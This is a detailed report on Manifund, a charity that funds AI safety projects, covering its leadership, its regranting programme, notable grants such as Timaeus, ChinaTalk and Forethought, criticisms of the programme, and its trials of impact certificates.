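# Manifund: its leadership, its AI safety regrantors and what they funded, 2023 to 2026

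## How Manifund began and how a regrant works

Manifund is a US charity that runs a website where donors fund projects. Most of the money goes to AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and to other projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Co-founder Austin Chen leads Manifund. Anyone can post a proposal on the site or donate to one, much as on Kickstarter. Since 2023 Manifund has also run a regranting programme, in which a donor gives a budget to a chosen individual, the regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. The amounts, the names and the regrantor's reasons are public on the site. By Manifund's count in November 2026, 520 projects on its site had received $18 million, including $5.64 million through regrantors.

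### Out of a prediction market

Chen and his co-founders started the company Manifold in December 2021. Its users bet play money, called mana, on questions about future events, and the resulting odds serve as a forecast. In 2022 the company set up a separate charity, Manifold for Charity. Its narrow purpose, Chen recalled in Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), was to let successful traders give their winnings away. The FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the crypto exchange FTX, provided the $500,000 in seed money. FTX's bankruptcy estate later tried to recover the money.

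Manifold could have used a fiscal sponsor instead of founding a charity. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and pays out money for a project without charitable status, usually for a fee. But the sponsor also has to approve of the work, and Chen already expected to want to try more unusual things than mana donations.

Within months, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and makes grants through it, wanted to run a grant round on impact certificates, which are tradable shares in the credit for a project's good results. He decided to test the idea on something small first. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* (2023) offered $20,000 for forecasting projects and sent applicants to a new site, Manifund. Manifold's engineers were busy, so Chen turned to Rachel Weinberg, then his girlfriend, whose programming projects he had seen. After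 checking with Alexander and the charity's advisers, he hired her for six weeks, and later full-time. Manifund wrote in its review of 2023 that a first working version of the site took two weeks.

Some sources date Manifund to 2022 and others to 2023. A tax-register entry for *Manifold for Charity* gives October 2022 as the date of establishment. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, a funding request to the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives January 2023, when work began on the site for Alexander. Both dates are correct because the legal entity was founded in 2022, then began funding projects and adopted the name Manifund in early 2023. Its legal name is still Manifold for Charity.

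Chen worked on Manifund half-time for its first year, while he was still an executive at Manifold. He left Manifold on 2 April 2024, gave back his unvested shares and explained his decision to leave in a note, *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* He wrote that the product had more or less settled and that the company's goals were now more daily users and the next round of investment, neither of which motivated him. He had also come to doubt prediction markets themselves, since the Manifold team did not use its own markets to make decisions. He had originally planned to build a giant technology company, get rich and give the money to charity, but after ChatGPT he no longer thought there was time. At Manifund he meant to fix funding for public goods, which he thought was broken, but how he would do it was still "kind of tbd".

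Manifund's staff has stayed very small. Weinberg, listed as founding engineer in Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), now works at Constellation, an AI safety centre in Berkeley. In February 2025 Manifund opened Mox, a workspace and events venue in San Francisco, and most of its hiring since then has been for Mox. An early fundraising page for the venue named Rachel Shu as space manager, Mattie Reyes for operations and Ara Hao as interior designer. Shu was Mox's director by March 2026, when Manifund's *The Fox Says* (2026) included the venue's appeal for a second year of funding. Chen has since written on Manifund that Shu has left for Sparrow, a new effort to build an AI safety hub in Washington. A 2026 Manifund hiring post listed about two full-time positions at the charity itself and about four at Mox, with the two teams working separately inside the same legal entity.

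In November 2026 the website listed two people under Manifund's own name. Chen was co-founder and chief executive. Caroline Ellison, who once ran FTX's sister trading firm Alameda Research, was senior researcher and worked on operations. Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, lists Chen as working 40 hours a week in 2024, with no pay shown, alongside two directors, Vishal Maini and Ross Rheingans-Yoo.

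### The path of one regrant

A regrant begins with a tax-deductible donation to Manifund. The donor then has some say over who will spend it. Manifund's 2025 announcement gave donors three options: let Manifund divide the money, add to an existing regrantor's budget, or nominate a new regrantor. Large donors pay an extra 5% towards Manifund's running costs and salaries, which is $5,000 on top of a $100,000 gift to regrantors. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* repeated the request for the current year.

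Some regrantors then pick proposals from the open site, but Manifund says most prefer projects they have found or started themselves. Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who worked on pandemic prevention at the charity 1Day Sooner, had about $50,000 to give in 2023. Joel Becker, another regrantor, told her about a project on diagnosing infections by genetic sequencing and on germ-killing ultraviolet light. Becker had a conflict of interest and gave no money. Kleinwaks gave $41,700 and published her reasons, as the programme requires. She wrote that the project had a fair chance of winning support from the British government at low cost, that the applicants faced an October deadline, and that her budget could cover the whole sum.

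Formally, a regrantor only recommends a grant, since the charity already holds the money. Manifund promises in its programme rules to review every grant before sending any money. Its staff check that the project is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. Registered charities and individuals qualify, companies may qualify after closer checks, and political campaigns and lobbying generally do not. Manifund may veto a grant for any reason, but it expects to defer to the regrantor most of the time.

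Regrantors may sometimes fund projects that they advise or take part in. Manifund applies a stricter test to these grants and generally forbids regrantors to pay their own salaries. Regrantors are useful because they know the people and the work at first hand, so a flat ban would be simpler but would conflict with the reason for having them. The drawback is that much depends on the judgement of two or three staff members, who also rely on the same regrantors for the programme's success. Publication is the main outside check on those staff.

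Once the grant passes, the recipient signs an agreement, receives the money in an account on the site and withdraws it by bank transfer. Routing the money through a charity matters because many wealthy donors keep their giving money in donor-advised funds, which mostly pay out only to registered charities, while the regrants Manifund likes best often go to a lone researcher or a group that does not legally exist yet. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* (2026) presents this as a selling point and invites people giving at least $50,000 to act as their own regrantors, choosing the projects while Manifund handles the sponsorship and paperwork.

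At the launch in 2023, Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and applicant. By 2025 it was advertising less than a week from recommendation to money in the bank "when needed", a figure for urgent cases rather than an average. The process is probably quick by the standards of the field, since one person decides and no committee has to meet. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund that year, Jesse Richardson described speed as the main point of the programme. Richardson acknowledged that regrantors had not been the largest funders of the research group Timaeus, but said they had been the first, and argued that gaining a few months matters a lot when AI moves so fast.

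### The launch of July 2023

The regranting programme exists because of one donor, whom Manifund calls "D" and has never named. D had liked the Future Fund's regranting, which ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and wanted to give about $1.5 million to regrantors D had personally chosen. D was introduced to Manifund in May 2023. Chen and Weinberg already had a website, a charity and a way of paying people, all built for Alexander's round, and were waiting for that round's projects to finish. They had also benefited from regranting themselves, since Manifold's first investment had begun with an offer from a Future Fund regrantor.

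In its July 2023 launch post, Manifund announced that it would distribute about $2 million over six months, $1.5 million of it from D. The 14 regrantors were all volunteers, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. D nominated those with the largest budgets, who were established figures in AI safety: Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume of Anthropic, Leopold Aschenbrenner (then at OpenAI), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave of FAR AI. The $400,000 was a maximum, not an amount set aside for each of them, since five budgets of that size would have exceeded D's gift.

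Manifund itself chose the regrantors with $50,000 budgets. It funded them from its own budget, mostly out of a general grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF supports many AI safety groups and is financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Manifund looked for people with little or no record of making grants, reasoning that a few very good picks would make up for the bad ones. One early pick was Qualy the Lightbulb, a pseudonymous Twitter personality, who soon withdrew. In 2026 Manifund wrote that it was happy with every past regrantor, "possibly excepting" Qualy.

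Manifund's launch post puts the Future Fund's earlier regranting programme at about $100 million over six months, some fifty times Manifund's pool. That figure seems to be the amount set aside rather than the amount spent. The Future Fund had allocated over $100 million to its trial, but by mid-June 2022 its regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. The programme had more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets of several million dollars.

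The Future Fund published many of its regrants but kept its list of regrantors private, which spared them a flood of requests. Manifund named all its regrantors and published their reasons for making grants. The Future Fund also paid its regrantors according to how much they granted and how well, with a bonus if it later funded the same projects itself. Chen suspected that this had created bad incentives. He could not decide whether to pay by the hour, by the grant or by commission, so he postponed the decision and launched with volunteers.

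Unpaid regrantors may not spend their budgets. A commenter who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaking fund in the effective altruism movement, warned of this at the launch. Chen replied that it was one of his main worries, since grants were already coming in more slowly than he had hoped. Apart from Hubinger, D's nominees were mostly too busy to look for projects, and until the last weeks of 2023 much of their pool seemed likely to go unspent. Manifund's explanation was that people of that standing will not give much time to a budget of $400,000. For 2025 it looked for regrantors who could spare at least five hours a month, and it mostly passed over people who could already direct money elsewhere.

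### Objections at the launch

When Manifund posted its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the sharpest criticism concerned Weinberg. An anonymous user wrote that the founder's girlfriend, who was young and had never made grants, was getting $50,000 to give away, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had married the month before, and explained how he had come to hire her. He said they each had a budget so that the people building the site would have to use it as regrantors do. Weinberg agreed with much of the criticism. She had at first told Chen that she did not want the role, and she accepted that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker. But she was writing nearly all the code, and making real grants had already led her to change the questions put to regrantors and the way the site displayed funding targets.

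Other readers accepted the point about testing but asked whether $10,000 would have taught her as much. Chen answered that $10,000 covers a month or two of one person's salary, or a single regrant. That is a fair argument for more than $10,000, but it hardly shows that both of them needed $50,000. Another commenter thought only the donor had standing to complain, and Manifund's team said it had told D in advance. But the small budgets came mainly from SFF's general grant, so D's knowledge is a weaker defence than it seems. The better defence is Chen's repeated point that both sets of grants were public and anyone could judge them.

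A second complaint was that the regrantors knew too many of the same people. One reader argued that regranting is meant to reach projects that central funders miss, and that regrantors drawn from a single network will miss many of the same projects. This reader could see nobody from Africa or Latin America and few people from Asia, and asked for more women, more humanities scholars and perhaps a regrantor sceptical of the group's outlook. One regrantor replied that he did live in Latin America, but that this had "basically no effect" on what he funded, and that what mattered was knowing about different opportunities. His reply corrects the reader on a fact but somewhat supports the main complaint, since living abroad does not by itself bring different contacts. Manifund's staff conceded that the group was heavily American and centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, attributed this to where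 they lived, and invited applications from elsewhere. Geographic coverage was among the criteria for 2025, but in 2026 Manifund still wrote that its list of hoped-for regrantors could use more people with networks in other countries and fields.

The last objection was to publishing everything. One of the first proposals on the site involved medical expenses, and the commenter from the LTFF thought only donors should see such details. Another reader pointed out that public requests do more harm to people with rare names than to those with common ones, because the request will turn up in every search for them, and they may decide not to apply. Chen thought almost everything should be public, except information that is dangerous in itself, such as how to build a bomb. He said that openness had served Manifold well, and that anyone who needed privacy could go to another funder, since Manifund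 was one small funder among several. He gave a 30% chance that he would change course within a year.

The programme rules still make every regrant public and send sensitive cases to other funders. This protects applicants who have another funder to go to and can wait, but it does less for those who need both privacy and a quick answer. The funders that Manifund recommends for confidential grants are slower, and Manifund started the programme partly because they were slow.

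## What the regrantors funded and what came of it

By July 2026, Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to *Where regrantors give*, a public Manifund dashboard that lists 22 regrantors.

Most of the money went to technical research. In 2023 Manifund sent $1.57 million to 27 projects in technical AI safety and $112,000 to ten in AI governance, a ratio of fourteen to one. The sums include some gifts from ordinary donors on the site, and a project could count in both categories. The imbalance probably reflects the choice of regrantors, since those with the largest budgets mostly did technical research or ran organisations that did. Manifund (2026) said it wanted more people from policy and advocacy for 2026.

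### Who supplied the money and who spent it

In 2023 the five regrantors nominated by the anonymous donor D shared about $1.4 million. Eleven others, chosen by Manifund, shared about $400,000. Hubinger made nine grants, the most of D's five. Aschenbrenner gave $400,000 for computing costs for research projects mentored by Ethan Perez, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Aschenbrenner gave the second half two months after the first, once he had seen some progress. Hume gave $150,000 to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

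The regrantors with smaller budgets included Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a crypto fund; Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS; and Renan Araujo of the think tank Rethink Priorities. Manifund soon began to reward regrantors who used their budgets well, and its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* announced an extra $50,000 each for Hubinger and Abramovitch.

D reviewed the grants that September, judged them somewhat better than expected and was open to funding another year. In the last weeks of December, Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave recommended more grants than the pool could cover, and Manifund had to refuse two that it would otherwise have approved. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all turned up at the end of the year.

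Manifund ran the programme again in 2024, but did not say in its later reviews who paid for it or confirm that D renewed. It had also asked Open Philanthropy for money in 2023, without success. Subtracting the 2023 and 2025 rounds from the total leaves roughly $1.2 million for the period between them. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks, Gleave, Hubinger, Kidd and Joel Becker made grants in that period, as did Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models.

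Manifund (2025) had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced the round's first ten regrantors, each with at least $100,000. It again did not name the donors. Besides Nanda and Becker, who was then at the AI evaluation group METR, the ten included Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, Lauren Mangla of Constellation, Gavin Leech of the consultancy Arb Research and the independent researcher Richard Ngo. The other three were Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, Aidan O'Gara of the philanthropic adviser Longview and Tamay Besiroglu of the start-up Mechanize. None of those three appears in the dashboard's list of grants for the round, but Kidd, Abramovitch, Perez, Alexandra Bates and Chen, who were not among the first ten, do.

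The table adds up the dashboard's entries for the six people who gave the most between April 2025 and June 2026.

| Regrantor | Employer | Grants | Total, about | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | 22 | $450,000 | Forethought |
| Joel Becker | METR | 11 | $350,000 | Lyptus Research |
| Ryan Kidd | MATS | 38 | $215,000 | Luthien and Inspect Evals, equally |
| Gavin Leech | Arb Research | 9 | $170,000 | A feature film about AI |
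| Richard Ngo | Independent | 3 | $120,000 | Apart Research |
| Ethan Perez | Anthropic | 2 | $110,000 | Forethought |

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Manifund's favourite example is the research group Timaeus. In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to spend six months on developmental interpretability, a way of trying to understand neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. They expected to find phase transitions, which are relatively sudden changes in how a network works. They planned to study these with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that few people had applied to AI safety.

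Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, gave $100,000. Rachel Weinberg, Abramovitch and Kidd then brought the total to $143,200. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, called this the "sweet spot" for regranting. A donor could have known from public information that Hubinger was a good researcher, but not that Hoogland was worth backing.

The team announced itself as Timaeus in October 2023 and received $455,000 from SFF later that autumn. Manifund and SFF both gave more in 2024. Coefficient Giving made two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus said it was merging into Resolution, a new AI safety organisation whose other founders came largely from the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant to date.

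Manifund (2026) estimated what Timaeus's first donors would have earned if it had been a start-up. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but much of the credit might belong to Geoffrey Irving, who came from the institute, so Manifund cautiously assigned Timaeus 20%. That share of $160 million is $32 million, about 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. At that rate, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund gives as its whole regranting budget to date.

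The arithmetic leaves out the dilution of early investors' shares. Investors who pay a sum *m* for a share *s* of a company value the whole company at *m/s*. Manifund counts each year's donations as one round and assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share in every round. Under these assumptions, the value of the whole company rises 53-fold. But each new round also creates new shares, so the first investors own a smaller part of the company. After *n* further rounds, their return is 53 × (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

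Manifund does not specify what share is sold in each round. If it is 20%, and there were three later rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the return is 53 × 0.8³, or about 27-fold. The original stake is then worth $3.9 million, less than the $5.2 million it was supposed to repay. This recalculation is not Manifund's, and it is as sensitive to guesses as the original. With 10% sold in each round, the stake is worth about $5.6 million, which is just enough. With 20% sold but half the credit for Resolution, it is worth $9.8 million.

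The larger problem is that the amount of money an organization raises doesn't measure its impact. Investors who value a company highly expect it to earn more than they put in, whereas the $160 million grant shows that one funder was willing to spend a great deal on Resolution's work, most of which has not happened yet. If that work goes badly, the size of the grant will make the result worse, because the money could have gone elsewhere.

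Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding even without Manifund. Hoogland said that the regrant let the team start months earlier, and that the public endorsements helped persuade SFF and others. He is a grateful recipient, but he is also well placed to know. On his account, Manifund's $143,000 bought several months of work and some credibility, which is different from having created a fifth of Resolution. It may still have been an excellent use of the money, since the team went on to publish numerous papers and Richardson considered the research agenda worth pursuing.

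Manifund also makes this more modest argument, which is the better of the two because it doesn't rely on imaginary shares. It cites a forecast, *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when AI research becomes fully automated. If the forecast is right, starting a safety project three months sooner could matter a lot.

### Four other early grants

In its appeal for the 2026 round, Manifund (2026) listed several more successes. It had asked Anthropic's Claude to rank all past regrants in hindsight, and the list largely followed that ranking. These are therefore the best of several hundred grants. Looking at the best grants is a reasonable way to judge a programme that expects a few large successes to make up for many failures, but it doesn't show how the typical grant turned out.

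In October 2023, Becker made one of the smaller grants, $7,200 to the philosopher Rob Long. Long was an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, with ideas for experiments and good contacts at the leading AI companies, but he was unsure whether to ask those companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker found this "preposterous" and paid for five weeks of Long's time so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and carried out an outside assessment of the welfare of Claude Opus 4. It is impossible to know whether he would have founded it without the grant.

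ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, received $38,000 from Becker and Hubinger between September 2023 and August 2024. Its two staff had been working part-time on $35,000 a year, and this was their first outside funding. Becker thought other donors were avoiding China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. By spring 2025 the newsletter had grown from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 and had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving and others.

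Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch gave $335,000 in late 2023 to Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them. Open Philanthropy and SFF had already provided about $2 million, which Manifund admits makes its grant less exciting. Manifund still estimates a tenfold return, based on a guess that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. The objections to the Timaeus calculation also apply here, where even the amount raised is an estimate.

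In the last of the four grants, Hendrycks gave $190,000 in January 2024 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They used the money to pay consultants to write about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The resulting Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) became the standard test for "unlearning", the attempt to remove such knowledge from a trained model. Manifund does not claim to have been the project's first funder.

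Some regrants also drew in other donors. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000 towards Leech's 2024 survey of AI safety research, and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who saw Manifund's post about it added $5,000. By 2026 Manifund was writing that Open Philanthropy had paid for "the rest", but according to Richardson, $12,000 came from other donors, and Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for a polished version aimed at policymakers.

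### Regrants that Manifund thought were poor fits

Richardson publicly singled out three of Manifund's own grants that he thought were wrong for the programme. They totalled $550,000, more than a tenth of everything regranted by mid-2026.

Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for a new test of frontier models. The proposal was confidential, so other funders could learn little from it. Richardson wondered why none of Epoch's existing large funders had paid for the project. He also worried that good tests help companies train more capable models. He pointed out that OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch test, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its questions.

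Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication planned by his own organisation, the Center for AI Safety. It launched as AI Frontiers, with Hendrycks as editor-in-chief. Richardson liked the publication but asked what the regranting programme had added, since donors who admired the Center's work could give to it directly and regrantors are meant to find other people's projects. Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers was only two weeks old. He said that his WMDP grant had similar characteristics and was a fairer example, because its results were already visible. This is a good reply, because Manifund counts WMDP among its successes and would have to drop it if a regrantor's involvement disqualified a project.

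The third was $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, a French group working on AI risk management. Richardson feared that its inexperienced leaders were expanding too fast. Gleave stood by the grant because SaferAI was one of very few groups with any influence on EU policy and could not take Open Philanthropy's money. Gleave seems to have the better case on Manifund's own criteria, because regrantors are supposed to look for groups that the largest funder cannot support.

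Chen noticed that all three grants were for $100,000 or more and were made by one very busy person to an organisation that already had funding. He did not want to make this a rule. He wrote that a single large grant is sometimes right, and that busy people are often busy because they are good.

### The 2025 round against its stated aim

For 2025, Manifund described regrants as fast, small grants of $5,000 to $50,000 that would start early-stage projects. It told regrantors that an organisation that had already raised $1 million should be known to the larger funders.

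Most of the 146 grants in the round fit that description, at least in size. By the dashboard's rounded figures, 86 were between $5,000 and $50,000, 54 were smaller and six were larger. The median was about $6,500. Many paid for modest expenses, such as conference travel or a few months of one person's time.

The six largest grants, however, made up about a third of the roughly $2 million, and the money was even more concentrated by project, since several regrantors often backed the same one. Eight projects received more than $50,000 each, for a combined 56% of the total. The top three, Forethought, Lyptus Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, received about a third.

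Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, received $365,000 from five regrantors. Nanda gave $200,000 after inviting Forethought to apply. Perez gave $100,000 and wrote that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own research. Both had informed reasons, but they were supporting an organisation that several regrantors already knew and admired.

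Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference venue in Berkeley, received $135,000 from four regrantors. Hobbhahn gave it about half of his remaining budget, though he noted that he had meant to fund individuals studying deceptive AI. Mangla and Larsen both argued that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual sources, and Manifund's guidance allows grants in that case. Both disclosed connections to Lightcone.

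Lyptus is a better match because it was an early-stage research group in Sydney, far from the usual centres of AI safety. However, the $150,000 that Becker alone gave it in April 2026 was three times the stated maximum. It is too early to tell what the money achieved.

### Part-time and professional grantmakers

Manifund gives money to people who make grants in their spare time because it thinks a newcomer's first $100,000 will often do more good than the last $100,000 a professional grantmaker gives away. Most people who work in a field know of a few good opportunities that nobody else has noticed, while a professional has to keep finding new ones and can know only so many people and subjects. Part-time grantmaking also lets experts keep their research jobs, and Manifund thinks it is easier to enlarge a good regrantor's budget than to hire and manage more staff at a foundation.

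This is a good argument for small budgets. It is weaker for large ones, because a regrantor who has used up those few opportunities is in the same position as the professional but has less time. The results so far fit this fairly well. Becker's $7,200 for Long depended on knowing him and his situation personally, so a foundation would have struggled to make that grant. The $365,000 for Forethought did not depend on such private knowledge.

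Part-time grantmakers also have problems. The year-end rush of 2023 came from people who had been too busy to look earlier. Chen recalled that regrantors had each waited for another to fund Timaeus and Apollo, even though everyone thought they were obviously good. Manifund complains of the same behavior among professional funders, calling it "funder chicken". Manifund also found in its 2023 review that regrantors and recipients had little contact once the money was paid, although it advertises closer relationships with grantees as an advantage of regranting.

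Manifund accepts that grantmaking may improve with practice, which is one reason it invited O'Gara, who already made grants at Longview. He could use a Manifund budget for grants too small or too risky for Longview, which rarely considered anything under $200,000. For donors, the two models may therefore work best together, with regrantors finding projects early and larger funders later funding those that do well, as happened with Timaeus and ChinaTalk. Manifund has not offered a comparison of its average grant with that of a professional fund, so nobody can say which model does more good per dollar.

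### The plan for 2026

Manifund described two versions of its next round. With $2 million, it would start 10 to 15 regrantors with $100,000 each and give more to those who made exciting grants. With $5 million, it would start 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each, for a total of $4 million, which would leave room for increases.

Manifund changed the smaller plan in a later post. It named 34 people it hoped to recruit and said that with $2 million it would like to give each of them $50,000. Many had agreed, but others had not yet answered. The list included Becker, by then at Anthropic, and Abramovitch, by then at Mechanize, along with Hoogland, Long and ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider. Smaller budgets for more people fit the argument about a newcomer's first $100,000 better than the original plan did, but they would also give a very small staff many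 more grants to check.

Manifund also wants some regrantors to bring their own money. Many of its best past regrantors worked at AI companies and had good judgement but little cash, and they now have more because those companies have risen in value. Manifund first tried self-funded regranting with a programme of very small grants run by Leo Gao. Regrantors can also invest or lend money instead of giving it away. Jueyan Zhang of the AI safety fund AISTOF has used Manifund to invest $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. Manifund generally returns any proceeds to the regrantor's account for further grants.

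Relying on AI wealth carries a risk, as Chen (2026) acknowledged in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. He asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose some 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that the field's older funders, including Tallinn, were also heavily exposed to such a fall. Donors had a separate reason to hesitate from September 2026, when *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) revealed that "Carol" was Ellison.

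Manifund does not appear to have published how much it raised for the 2026 round. Its running total for regrants rose from $5.1 million in July to $5.64 million in November. That is about the same monthly pace as in the 2025 round and well below the pace a $5 million programme would need.

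## Impact certificates and open crowdfunding

Manifund built its website for impact certificates, but regranting soon overtook them. In 2023, by Manifund's count, 34 projects raised $45,000 by selling certificates, while ordinary grants came to about $2 million.

### How a certificate works

Impact certificates apply start-up investing to charity. In a hypothetical example, a founder needs $2,000 to run workshops. She values the project at $5,000 and sells 40% of it to investors for $2,000. A year later, a charitable funder looks at the results, decides they are worth $10,000 and buys the whole certificate at that price. The investors receive $4,000, twice what they put in, and the founder receives $6,000 for the 60% she kept. If the funder had paid only $3,000, the investors would have received $1,200 and lost $800.

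Retroactive funding means paying for a project once its results are known. It appeals to funders because they can judge what a project achieved more easily than they can predict it. Investors make the predictions instead and risk their own money on them. Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes an auction for setting the first price. The founder names a minimum, investors bid, and the project goes ahead only if the bids reach that minimum.

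### The trials of 2023 and 2024

Scott Alexander's forecasting mini-grants came first. He promised to spend $20,000 to $40,000 on finished projects, and investors put $33,220 into 18 projects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy at the median valuation.

At those prices, 17 of the 18 projects lost money. The exception was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, which had attracted 60 students instead of the expected ten. One investor had bought all the shares for $300, and the judges valued them at $7,500. The teacher had kept no shares, so he got none of the profit. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, a student forecasting tournament and a betting calculator, making those profitable too.

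The organisers paid out about $31,000, of which about $4,300 went to the founders of the tournament and the calculator, who had kept shares. Investors as a group therefore lost at least $6,400, about a fifth of their money.

Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. Nothing had broken, but he and Chen doubted many of the investors' choices. The best-funded project spent $8,000 subsidising bets on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and the judges could not see what this added. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a page that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its founder valued it at $20,000. The judges later thought it was worth $6,000. The founder built it with his own money, but an ordinary grant could have covered his costs.

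Devansh Mehta's project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India, was unfinished when the judges evaluated it. They therefore had to predict its outcome, which retroactive funding is meant to make unnecessary. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the judges, recommended $50,000, but the median recommendation was $1,000. Alexander let Mehta and his main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded. Manifund rated the trial as a whole 6 out of 10 in a note on Astral Codex Ten and 7 out of 10 in its review of the year.

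Manifund also tried certificates for essays. Open Philanthropy was offering $225,000 in prizes for essays about AI, and Manifund invited entrants to sell part of their possible winnings in advance. Entrants did this for only five essays, none of which won, and Manifund rated the attempt 2 out of 10. A $6,000 contest with ChinaTalk attracted no investors and fewer entries than Manifund had hoped.

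The Manifold Community Fund ran from November 2023 to February 2024 and paid $16,000 to 12 projects for users of the prediction market Manifold. Manifund judged the work every month instead of once at the end. Nobody accepted the early offers, because they covered only the work done so far and founders expected more later. Manifund also added an automated trader so that people could buy and sell shares at any time, but they couldn't bet against a project whose shares they didn't own, and prices stayed too high. The best projects had raised nothing from investors beforehand, so Manifund thought a simple prize would have worked as well.

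The largest market accompanied the Astral Codex Ten (ACX) grants of 2024. Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, and projects he turned down could sell certificates instead. US securities law had limited investing in the first trial to the wealthy. This time anyone could invest, but they could only give their winnings to other charities, as Astral Codex Ten explained at the launch. Twelve projects reached their funding minimums and raised about $50,000. Because investors were scarce, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave them $500 each to invest. A donor provided the money and later added $5,000 for one of the volunteers. The volunteers helped direct about $17,000, roughly a third of the total.

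Five funders had expressed interest in buying the results in 2025, including SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the next round of ACX grants. They were to pay what they would have granted in advance, divided by the project's chance of success. For example, if the LTFF would have granted $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of success, it would pay $40,000 after the conference succeeded.

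By 2025, Alexander thought this rule wasn't specific enough, because he would be judging a track record instead of a proposal. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* discussed either asking expert evaluators what the results were worth or somehow disguising finished projects as new applications. That October, nineteen months after the market opened, he wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that he hadn't got to the certificates yet, so investors still did not know whether they had gained or lost.

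### Why certificates did not catch on

Chen gave his own list of problems in the 2023 review. A certificate market needs founders, investors and a later funder all at once. The later funder is the hardest to find, because most donors think about what to fund next and have to be persuaded to pay for work already done. Investors need a grantmaker's skills and time. The system takes a lot of explaining, and it takes many months to learn whether anyone chose well. Chen had also hoped that investors would seek out good projects and help them along, as venture capitalists do, but few did, perhaps because the sums were so small.

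Some sceptics objected to the design itself. In the comments on Manifund's announcement of the 2024 market, one reader imagined a project that costs $1 and does $10 worth of good. An ordinary funder pays $1 and has $9 left for other things. With a certificate, the funder may pay $10 for the same project, and the investors or the founder keep the extra $9.

Another reader replied that Alexander had already had the chance to fund these projects and had passed, so investors could profit only by spotting something he had missed. This is a good defence of the 2024 market, but it leaves certificates as a second chance for rejected projects, a much smaller role than Manifund wanted for them. A third commenter worried more about the investors, who seemed to be taking extra risk for no extra reward. The pricing rule supports that worry, since an investor who pays $20,000 for the whole of the LTFF's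 hypothetical conference gets $40,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, and only breaks even on average.

By early 2024, Manifund had become less excited about certificates and still had not found a case where they improved funding decisions. In 2026, Chen proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Alexander and Paul Christiano, one of the idea's originators, but nobody signed up. Chen later wrote in Manifund's account of impact markets that small trials "didn't pan out", because the results at that scale did not justify the complication.

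Chen still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate giving on a large scale, but he now thinks ordinary companies could provide many of the benefits. Small funders could buy shares in a company that does useful work, and large funders could later reward it with a prize or buy shares at a higher price. Company law already has rules for dividing the proceeds. A large funder would still have to agree to pay for finished work, which was the hardest part of Chen's original list.

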